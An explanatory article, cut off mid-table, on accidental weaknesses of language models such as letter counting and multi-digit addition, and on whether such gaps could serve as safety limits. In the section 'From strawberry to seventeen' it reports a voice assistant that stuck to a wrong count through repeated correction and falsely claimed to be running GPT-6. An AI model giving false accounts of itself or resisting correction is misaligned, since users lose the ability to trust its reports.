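# Accidental capability holes in language models and whether they can serve as safety limits

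## How language models learn, and what counts as an accidental hole

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of a huge body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then use example answers and rewards to shape it into an assistant, which is called post-training. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do expert work in many fields but also fail at tasks that most people find trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, yet models that take in images often did badly at counting the objects in a scene. It calls this profile "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and adds that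 users have trouble working out where the holes are.

Many of these holes arise by accident from the way software splits text into pieces, from how rarely a fact or a language appears in the training data, or from the order in which a model reads facts. They interest people who work on AI safety because nobody can use a model to do something dangerous if the model cannot do it. Whether this reasoning holds depends on the kind of hole, and telling the kinds apart requires some knowledge of how models learn.

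### From text to numbers

A model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts text into numbers. A list with one number per word would always be incomplete, because people keep coining words. Using one number per letter would cover everything but make the sequences very long. The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way of compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Their procedure starts with single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the developer chooses.

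The code that Sennrich and colleagues published runs on a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. With an underscore for the end of a word, the pair e + s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and the code takes the one it met first. Suppose the ten letters and the end mark get the numbers 0 to 10, in order of appearance and with the mark last. Ten merges then add ten tokens:

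| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 11 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 12 |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ | 13 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 14 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 15 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | 16 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | 17 |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ | 18 |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ | 19 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | 20 |

"Newest" is now the single number 18. The rarer "widest" is still split into three pieces, wi, d and est_, which the model receives as 20, 9, 13. The advantage of this method is that it can also encode words that never occurred in the toy text. For example, the same merges turn "lowest" into low and est_, or 15, 13.

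Tokenization removes the spelling of words. "Newest" contains two e's, but the number 18 doesn't show this. "Newest" and "lowest" share their last four letters but no numbers. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the well-known trouble with counting the r's in "strawberry" to tokenization. It reports that real vocabularies hold about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

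Models still learn some spelling. The model replaces each token number with a long list of learned values, its embedding, and tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar values. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small classifier to tell from an embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. The classifier scored 84.0 percent on the embeddings of GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the model gains partial knowledge of letters it was never given, but this falls far short of being able to read them.

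### Learning by predicting the next token

Pretraining has one objective. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model assigns the probability

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, which is the same as a sum with one term per token:

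loss = −log P(t₁) − log P(t₂ | t₁) − … − log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01. The loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to lower the average loss per token. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

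*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) recommends understanding language models through the task of predicting the next word, together with the distribution of the training text and the model's architecture. On that view, some successes are surprising, such as a next-word predictor's ability to handle a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, even if it makes mistakes.

Because the loss is an average over all tokens, common patterns dominate it. Improving on a pattern that makes up one token in a hundred counts a hundred thousand times as much as the same improvement on one that makes up one in ten million. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss of individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped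 over a short stretch of training, and went flat again. Many tokens had this drop early in training, fewer and fewer had it later, and some never did.

Model size sets a limit here too. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out a simplified case in which a model has room for only N features, spread over several tasks. The best such model keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task times the strength of the feature:

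utility = π × λ

For example, one task might make up 95 percent of the data and another 5 percent, each with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore learns only features of the common task, and a model with room for five also learns one from the rare task. More data does not help the smaller model learn the rare task, because the ranking stays the same.

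Huang and colleagues then inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies into the training of real language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. This suggests that holes due to rarity should shrink as models grow, but these models are small by current standards, and the result doesn't establish how large a model must be to close a given hole. A small model that fails to learn a task may still be able to represent it. In the simplified setting, each task could be learned by itself, and the failure came from competition with the other tasks.

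Under the formula, the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, and in most current models a token's internal representation also draws only on earlier tokens. When a list comes before a question, the model therefore processes the list without any information about the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested sending the whole prompt twice so that the second copy can draw on all of the first. In one task, which gives a list of fifty names and asks for the twenty-fifth, repetition raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33 to 97.33 percent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve performance, so the gain came from the repeated content.

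### Stored knowledge and knowledge in context

A model can use stored knowledge, which it recalls from its weights, or knowledge in context, which appears in the prompt or earlier in the conversation. The same model can handle a fact well in one form and badly in the other.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared learning from the prompt with learning from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of data. They used descriptions of invented celebrities, which no model could have seen before, and either fine-tuned a model on them or pasted them all into the prompt. They then gave the model a description and asked for the name, although the relevant training sentences had always put the name first. The model was nearly perfect with the text in the prompt but scored near zero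 after simple fine-tuning. This is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall A when asked about B.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. The test for "known" is strict, since a model fails it by missing one question of the four, and developers probably favour Wikipedia in training. Even so, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

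### The bare model and the model with help

When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. So it matters whether a test uses a bare model, which answers at once without visible reasoning, search or code, or a model with some of that help. Visible reasoning is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. These steps become part of the context, so later tokens can build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model tried "a pencil" and "a candle" before answering "a coffee bean".

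Products can add capabilities that a model lacks on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other software. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for strengths that compensate for deep weaknesses elsewhere, such as retrieval used to make up for poor memory. It argues that these workarounds hide the weakness and leave the system brittle. That is a fair criticism if the goal is to understand the model, but for safety the system usually matters more, because a person with bad intentions can use its web access too.

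### What counts as a hole

An accidental hole is a task that a model does much worse than its general ability suggests, though nobody intended the weakness. For example, a model that can do advanced mathematics but cannot read a clock has a hole, though few would say the same of a weak model that fails at advanced mathematics. Holes also depend on the set-up, so a hole in the bare model may disappear when the model can write a few lines of code.

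A refusal can look like an accidental hole from the outside, but the model can do the task and declines, usually because post-training taught it to. Testers have to get past refusals to measure what a model can do. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities".

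Poor prompting is harder to separate from a hole. The model has the ability, but the tester did not draw it out. In the example of the fifty names, anyone who saw only the 21 percent result would have reported a hole. A test's settings can also hide an ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.08 percent on a mathematics test when answers were limited to eight tokens and 93.18 percent when the limit was 1,024. The shorter limit cut off almost every response before the model reached an answer.

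Less extreme versions are common. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget. Scores on several hard tests kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher with large ones, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' abilities most. Readers often cannot check for this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. It seems sensible to speak of a hole only after testers have made a reasonable effort to elicit the capability, and only for the set-up they describe.

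A deliberate limit is a weakness that developers create or keep on purpose so that a model cannot do something dangerous, for instance by leaving a subject out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats limits on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence as a family of safety tools, and gives the example of a robotic lawn mower, which has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. In a single test, a deliberate limit and an accidental hole can look the same, because the model fails in both cases. But the developer of a deliberate limit has some idea of what it should block and a reason to check that it still does. Nobody is responsible for checking that an accidental hole is still there, and the developer may well be trying to fix it.

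Showing that a model cannot do something is hard in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. An accidental hole could serve as a safety limit only if the model still could not do the task when it had time to reason and tools to use, and if the next model could not do it either.

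## Counting the letters in a word

In 2024, people began asking chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but even the largest models answered two (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026). Few people need a chatbot to count letters, but the question became famous because a child can answer it. It has since become one of the more closely studied accidental holes.

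### Why the letters are nearly invisible

A model receives token numbers, not letters. Rabe and colleagues list how GPT-4's tokenizer splits sixteen ways of writing "strawberry", with and without capitals, punctuation or a space in front. On its own, the word becomes str, aw and berry. In capitals after an apostrophe, it becomes 'S, TR, AW, B and ERRY. The sixteen variants use 22 different tokens, and the model has to learn that these sequences stand for the same ten letters.

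The training text gives it little help. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, explain this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let W be a word, C its letters, X the text around it, and H the uncertainty:

I(W; C) = H(C) − H(C | W)

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

A word determines its letters, so H(C | W) is zero and the first quantity is as large as it can be. But the model receives an arbitrary number in place of the word, along with the surrounding text. That text contains almost no information about letters, because people who can see how a word is spelled have no reason to mention it. The second quantity is therefore close to zero, as far as a model can estimate it from training data.

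Suppose every word had its own token, and somebody gave every word in the language a new random spelling. The sequence of token numbers would stay the same, and so would a model trained on it. The model therefore could not contain any information about the old spellings or the new ones.

Cosma and colleagues then measured how slowly models learn letters. They trained small models, with about 10 million weights, on an artificial language whose vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 tokens. Within each vocabulary, all the invented words had the same length, either four, six or eight letters, and each word was one token. If a task altered a word, the tokenizer split the result into single letters. The models practised 19 tasks. Seven rearranged whole words, for example by reversing their order. The other twelve mostly changed letters, for example by removing every r, capitalizing every third letter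 or writing the sentence backwards. None involved counting, so a failure could not come from weak arithmetic.

The models picked up the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, late in training. Larger vocabularies and longer words delayed the rise, roughly in proportion to

√(number of tokens × letters per token)

This comes to 64 for 1,024 tokens of four letters and 512 for 32,768 tokens of eight letters, so the second model needs about eight times as many training steps. The formula comes from percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected once it has enough links. Here the links are facts of the form "this token contains this letter". Cosma and colleagues conclude that a model learns that the word "strawberry" contains an r in much the same way as it learns that strawberries are red, but people write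 about the colour more often than the spelling.

On sentences from Wikipedia, split with the tokenizers of two real models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain model did not learn the letter tasks at all during the run. The models tested were tiny, so we can't infer from this result when a large model would learn them. But it suggests that developers are making the problem worse by enlarging their models' vocabularies. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

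### How models learn some spelling anyway

The mutual information is small but not zero. Sato and Sasano's classifier found traces of letters in GPT-J's embeddings. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier that detected only length would beat chance. To rule this out, the researchers matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter. This lowered the scores of GPT-J and the older GPT-2 by only about four percentage points, so most of the signal remained.

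To find out where it comes from, they trained a small model from scratch on about 13 billion tokens of web text, then repeated the training on two scrambled versions of the text. One version replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string. The other replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, both with ordinary subword tokens and with one token per word. Guessing would give 50 percent.

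| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each vocabulary item replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Each letter replaced at random | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The right-hand column confirms the thought experiment. When each word is one token and its spelling is unrelated to its meaning, the embeddings contain no trace of the letters. Embeddings trained on ordinary text do contain some, because spelling and meaning are related there. Adverbs often end in -ly and plurals in -s, and several words that begin with "sl" have to do with sliding. When Sato and Sasano stripped such endings from the training text, the whole-word figure fell from 61.2 to 57.3.

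The 58.2 percent in the bottom row is surprising because that text is pure noise. The text's only regularity comes from the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding joins letters in a fixed order of priority. If it joins b and c early, a token that ends in b will rarely stand right before one that begins with c, since the tokenizer would already have merged the two letters. The order of the tokens therefore carries some information about the letters at their edges. To test this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with every possible string of one to three letters and trained a model on the noise. The classifier scored 62.4 percent. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removes the effect of the merge order, the score dropped to 50.1 percent.

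English spelling also gives the classifier clues. In another run, the researchers split words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent, erp, ris and e. The classifier was at chance for blocks at the start of a word but reached 80.3 percent for later blocks, because the preceding letters limit what can follow.

Clues like these work best for short tokens. Accuracy was 80.4 percent for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 percent for those of seven or more. Sato and Sasano used a small model and only English text, and they could not rule out that some pages spelled words out, as word lists and spelling rules do. A large model is trained on far more such pages, so it may learn more of its spelling from them.

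### A count that the model encodes but does not use

Even a model with good information about a word's letters has to turn it into a count. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues studied what happens inside a model between the word and the answer in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent, and the models did about that well. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Post-trained versions reached around 40 percent.

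Each layer of a model updates a list of internal values for every token. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the letter count from these values. At the last token of the word, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers. It worked on words that were not in its training data, and also when the model went on to answer incorrectly. The count was harder to read at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number. The researchers looked for a component that carries the count from the word to that position and found only small contributions scattered over many layers.

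They also translated the values in each layer into probabilities for the possible answers. In the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the second-to-last layer lowered the probability of the correct count by about 4 percent, and the last layer lowered it by about another 17 percent. In the Llama model of the same size, nearly all of the loss, about 7.5 percent, came from one part of the last layer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it.

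That may be too strong. These figures come from prompts that the models got wrong, and whenever a model gives a wrong answer, the right one must have been outranked at some point. The classifier also learned from thousands of examples, so it may have worked out a count from scattered letter information that the model never learned to combine. In that case, the last layers simply fall back on a common answer. But on either reading, the model contains much of the information and fails to use it when it answers immediately. This makes the hole less reliable as a safety limit, because it is usually easier to get a model to use information it has than to supply information it lacks.

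Increasing model size from 2 or 3 billion weights to 7 to 9 billion made no difference. Even the larger models are small by current standards, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

### Is tokenization really the cause?

Most explanations of the strawberry problem go no further than tokenization. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts that tokenization is the cause, because "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens must be thoroughly familiar to any model. We can answer that objection fairly well with the mutual information I(X; C), since a model can process a million recipes that mention strawberries and get hardly any evidence about the letters in the word.

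The results of Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, are a harder test for the usual explanation. They put four kinds of question to seven models, none newer than 2024, about more than 10,000 English words of four to ten letters. The models answered correctly this often, in percent:

| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77.3 | 89.5 |
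| How many different letters are there? | 48.0 | 65.5 |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6 | 64.7 |
| Where does this letter last occur? | 32.4 | 63.1 |

Counting was the easiest of the four questions, but the 77 percent probably overstates the models' ability. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so "one" is a good guess. Mistral 7B, the weakest model overall, got 72 percent on counting but only 16 percent on the last position. Its counting accuracy was more strongly correlated with the true count than any other model's, falling as the letter occurred more often. When Datta and colleagues made the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common, models about the size of Mistral 7B did little better than guessing.

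Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word correlated with wrong answers. For counting, the way the tokenizer split the word hardly mattered. The average correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens was −0.05, and with the number of letters per token it was −0.14. The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) mattered more. Tokenization mattered more in the questions about position. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, the strongest predictor of an error was the length of the token that contained the letter, though the correlations were still modest, at −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last.

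Experiments that change how words are split into tokens give very different results. The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization* describes a study from the University of British Columbia and Yale that used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could not alter the tokenizers, so they formatted the strings to make them split differently. Counting accuracy varied by up to 80 percent. Putting spaces or commas between the letters improved it by 13 to 40 percent, and the models did best when every letter had its own token.

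These findings conflict less than they seem to. *CharBench* compares words tokenized in the ordinary way, mostly into pieces of several letters. The r's in "strawberry" are hidden whether the word is one piece or three, so there is no strong reason for the number of pieces to matter. Separators expose the individual letters. Uzan and Pinter object that this comparison isn't clean, because the added characters introduce noise, lengthen the input and make it unlike the training text. They are right, and the extra length might even help by giving the model more positions to compute with. But unfamiliar input should generally make a model worse, and here the models did better. The separator experiments are the stronger evidence, and they indicate that tokenization is a major cause of the hole.

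It isn't the only cause. Some models go wrong even when they have written out the letters one by one.

### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

The strawberry question soon stopped being a good test because it was so widely known. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers responded to the publicity of 2024 with fixes for this particular question. In August 2025, users found that ChatGPT, with the newly released GPT-5, could count the r's in "strawberry" but said "blueberry" had three b's. Most other leading models got both words right by then.

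On April 28, 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that users quickly tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, and that one user got the answer 1. The reporter repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and got 3 for "strawberry" and 2 for "cranberry". This looks like a patch for one word, though a single wrong answer can't prove that. In June, Yank-Jacobs found Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, reporting p's in "Google".

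OpenAI released a voice model, GPT-Live-1, on July 8, 2026. Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* that it told a user "seventeen" has two e's and also had trouble with "strawberry", which most models could handle by then. When the same user tried "seventeen" again in September, the assistant answered three, spelled the word correctly with all four e's, and stuck to three through several rounds of correction, according to Landymore (2026) in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. Because the letters were by then in the conversation, hidden spelling cannot explain why the assistant kept answering three. The cause has to be the counting or a tendency to stay with an earlier answer.

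The assistant also told the user that it was running GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this, saying it was still GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so. The user asked why objecting didn't trigger that step, and the employee called it a "good point".

Cases like these show that the failure still occurs but not how often, because people rarely post videos of chatbots counting correctly. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured the rates. They tested models including GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini, which they ran at low and high reasoning effort. The 1,700 tasks were practical ones that depend on single characters and otherwise need little reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct results for six of the tasks.

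| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34 | 94 | 42 | 97 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters swapped in | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 |
| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
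| Line up the columns of a table | 21 | 36 | 34 | 59 |

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its ability to reason, so we can't tell from the first two columns what caused the difference. The last two columns are more informative because they compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning. On the Gomoku diagonals, changing only the amount of reasoning raised the model's score from 42 to 97 percent. Transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, show how reasoning helps. The model writes out the contents of each token character by character, which makes every character a separate token in its context.

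Hou and colleagues also found that GPT-4 used 55 tokens on average on the sequence conversions, while GPT-5 used 2,358. More reasoning did not always help. A small reasoning model with 7 billion weights improved on this task up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse, and DeepSeek-R1 once used over 12,000 tokens to split up a simple row of a board. Ciphers and tables remained difficult for every model. GPT-5's cipher output, though, was on average 96 percent similar to the right answer, so many of its failures were probably small errors in a long string.

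The newest models in the benchmark date from 2025, and those of late 2026 may well do better. The row on biological sequences shows how quickly such a limit can disappear. GPT-4 got only a third of these conversions right, while GPT-5 got nearly all of them right. GPT-4's errors were at most a modest obstacle to misuse in biology, because the conversions follow a fixed table and a few lines of ordinary code can do them without a language model.

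### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy for a user is to ask the model to spell the word out first, with the letters separated. In the study that The Decoder describes, models that reasoned step by step while the letters were still grouped into tokens did worse than models that didn't reason at all. Spelling the word out takes extra tokens and time, which is especially a problem for a voice assistant that has to reply immediately. It also works less well for small models. In *SubTokenTest*, reasoning models with 7 billion weights often did worse than ordinary models of the same size.

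Running code avoids the problem. As Uzan and Pinter point out, the strawberry question amounts to count('r', 'strawberry'), which a computer gets right every time. The product needs a tool that runs code, and the model has to call it when needed, which is the harder condition to meet. GPT-Live-1 had help available when it miscounted "seventeen", and a model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to look for help.

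Developers can also train the skill directly. Cosma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and He in which fine-tuning made models much better at simple text editing without harming their general abilities. Such training takes little compute compared with pretraining. Depending on the examples, though, a model can learn to spell and count or just learn that the answer for "strawberry" is three, and developers have to test it on other words to tell which.

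A more thorough approach is to give the model the spelling together with the token. Cosma and colleagues added a small module, about a million weights on top of their 10 million, that lets each token draw on its own letters. The letter tasks then emerged early in training, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and the module also helped on text from Wikipedia. Rabe and colleagues made a simpler change. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes (the units in which computers store text, one per English letter) its own embedding. They then combined the embeddings of a token's first 16 bytes, marked with their positions, and averaged the result with the token's usual embedding:

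new embedding = ½ × (token embedding + spelling embedding)

This adds almost no computation. In a model with roughly 800 million weights that answered at once, it raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. With or without the spelling, the model scored zero at writing words backwards, because it kept writing them forwards. So a small model can have the spelling and still be unable to do much with it. A side effect is more attractive to a developer, because models with spelling reached the same loss with about 8 percent less computation across the range of sizes tested. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, and finding out requires a new pretraining run.

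Byte-level models drop the tokenizer entirely and read every character, but this makes their input longer. If a token averages four letters, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 4,000 bytes. The parts of the model that handle one position at a time then do four times the work, and attention, which compares pairs of positions, does sixteen times as much. Rabe and colleagues write that byte-level models can match or exceed token-based models given the same data, but Cosma and colleagues write that byte-level models learn more slowly and need significantly more data. Newer designs let the model group bytes by itself to save computation, but Rabe and colleagues consider these designs riskier to adopt for large training runs because they are complex. According to Hou and colleagues, even models without a tokenizer struggle with character-level tasks.

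Researchers can also feed single letters to an existing model, since its vocabulary contains them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, did this with four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, lost between 3.5 and 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, while a Llama model with 3 billion weights lost between 31 and 36. The researchers found that the models' early layers put many of the words back together from their letters, and that removing these rebuilt words sharply reduced accuracy. Models trained on tokens apparently depend on words even when they get letters, so switching the input to letters is no substitute for training on characters from the start.

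Developers keep using subword tokens because they work well for nearly everything except counting letters. They keep sequences short, which makes training and answering cheaper and lets more text fit into the context. Most users never need to know how many r's a word has, and for those who do, reasoning or a line of code is usually enough. A developer therefore has little reason to spend money on improving letter counting in the bare model. That could change with any new model. For instance, if savings like the 8 percent that Rabe and colleagues measured hold at full scale, the developer would adopt spelling-aware embeddings to save money, which would also improve letter counting.

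## Adding long numbers and repeating unused tokens

The separator experiments with letters were not conclusive, since the added characters might themselves have affected the answers. Experiments with long numbers have better controls and show the tokenizer's effect more directly. So does a model's failure to repeat certain strings because their tokens almost never appeared in its training data.

### Where the tokenizer cuts a number

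Byte-pair encoding handles digits like any other characters, so GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear pattern. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every string of one, two or three digits its own token. The tokenizer split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. People place commas starting from the right, so the thousands line up when one number is written above another.

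Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Splitting the numbers from the right gives three small sums: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Each result is one token of the answer. In other problems, a group may carry a 1 to the group on its left, but the groups still match.

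When the numbers are cut from the left, the small sums are 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. The leading 1 of 1153 carries over, leaving 1183, 153 and 6. Joined together, these give the right answer, but the model has to write it as the tokens 118, 315 and 36. The token 315 combines the last digit of one sum with the first two digits of the next.

Singh and Strouse tested OpenAI's March 2023 models on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers. The service accepted only text, so they added commas to make the tokenizer split the digits from the right. Each prompt also contained eight solved examples in the same format. GPT-3.5 got 75.6 percent right with the ordinary split and 97.8 percent with the split from the right. GPT-4 got 84.4 and 98.9 percent.

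Commas might help for other reasons, such as being common in the training text or adding tokens that give the model more room to compute. So the researchers also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, and GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas. They then put separators where the tokenizer normally splits the number. This matched the number of tokens in the prompt, but the gain disappeared. With this control, the researchers answer the objection that Uzan and Pinter raised against separated letters, at least for numbers.

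The errors were very regular. On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with the ordinary cut got about 94 percent right when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers, but only 8.25 percent right when the answer was one digit longer, as in the example above. In nearly all of these wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit comes from the first sum but falls in the second token. This plausibly explains the errors, though Singh and Strouse did not establish how the model adds.

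Numbers of different lengths also don't line up when the tokenizer cuts from the left. Two thirds of the easier problems paired such numbers, so misaligned inputs did little harm as long as the answer lined up with the longer number. The number of carries made no clear difference, though more carries make addition harder for people.

GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the solved examples showed it how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less.

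Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the way numbers are split into tokens matters mainly because it determines how much the model must work out in one step. They trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, using either one token per digit or one per number. They wrote the digits in reverse, so that every carry came from digits the model had already produced. The best digit-by-digit models reached 100 percent accuracy, and the best whole-number models 85.3 percent. When the question used one format and the answer the other, how fast and how reliably a model learned depended on the answer's format. The best runs of the two mixed designs reached almost the same accuracy, 98.9 and 98.6 percent, so the format affects how hard the task is to learn more clearly than what a model can eventually achieve.

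Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens doesn't prevent every addition error. Models usually write the leading digit first, but carries come from the right. For example, 445 + 554 is 999 but 446 + 554 is 1000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the question. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by the same three researchers, found that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. This limited every model tested when adding several numbers, whatever its tokenizer.

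### Arithmetic in newer models

Singh and Strouse found that the effect of the cut shrank in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a bad cut.

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen and the early Llama models as using single digits, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models as using tokens of up to three digits. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained models of roughly equal size on the same data but split the numbers differently for each, and single digits did best across the arithmetic operations. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that commas still help some newer models but hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already splits numbers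 into single digits.

Visible reasoning has made a larger difference. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
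|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
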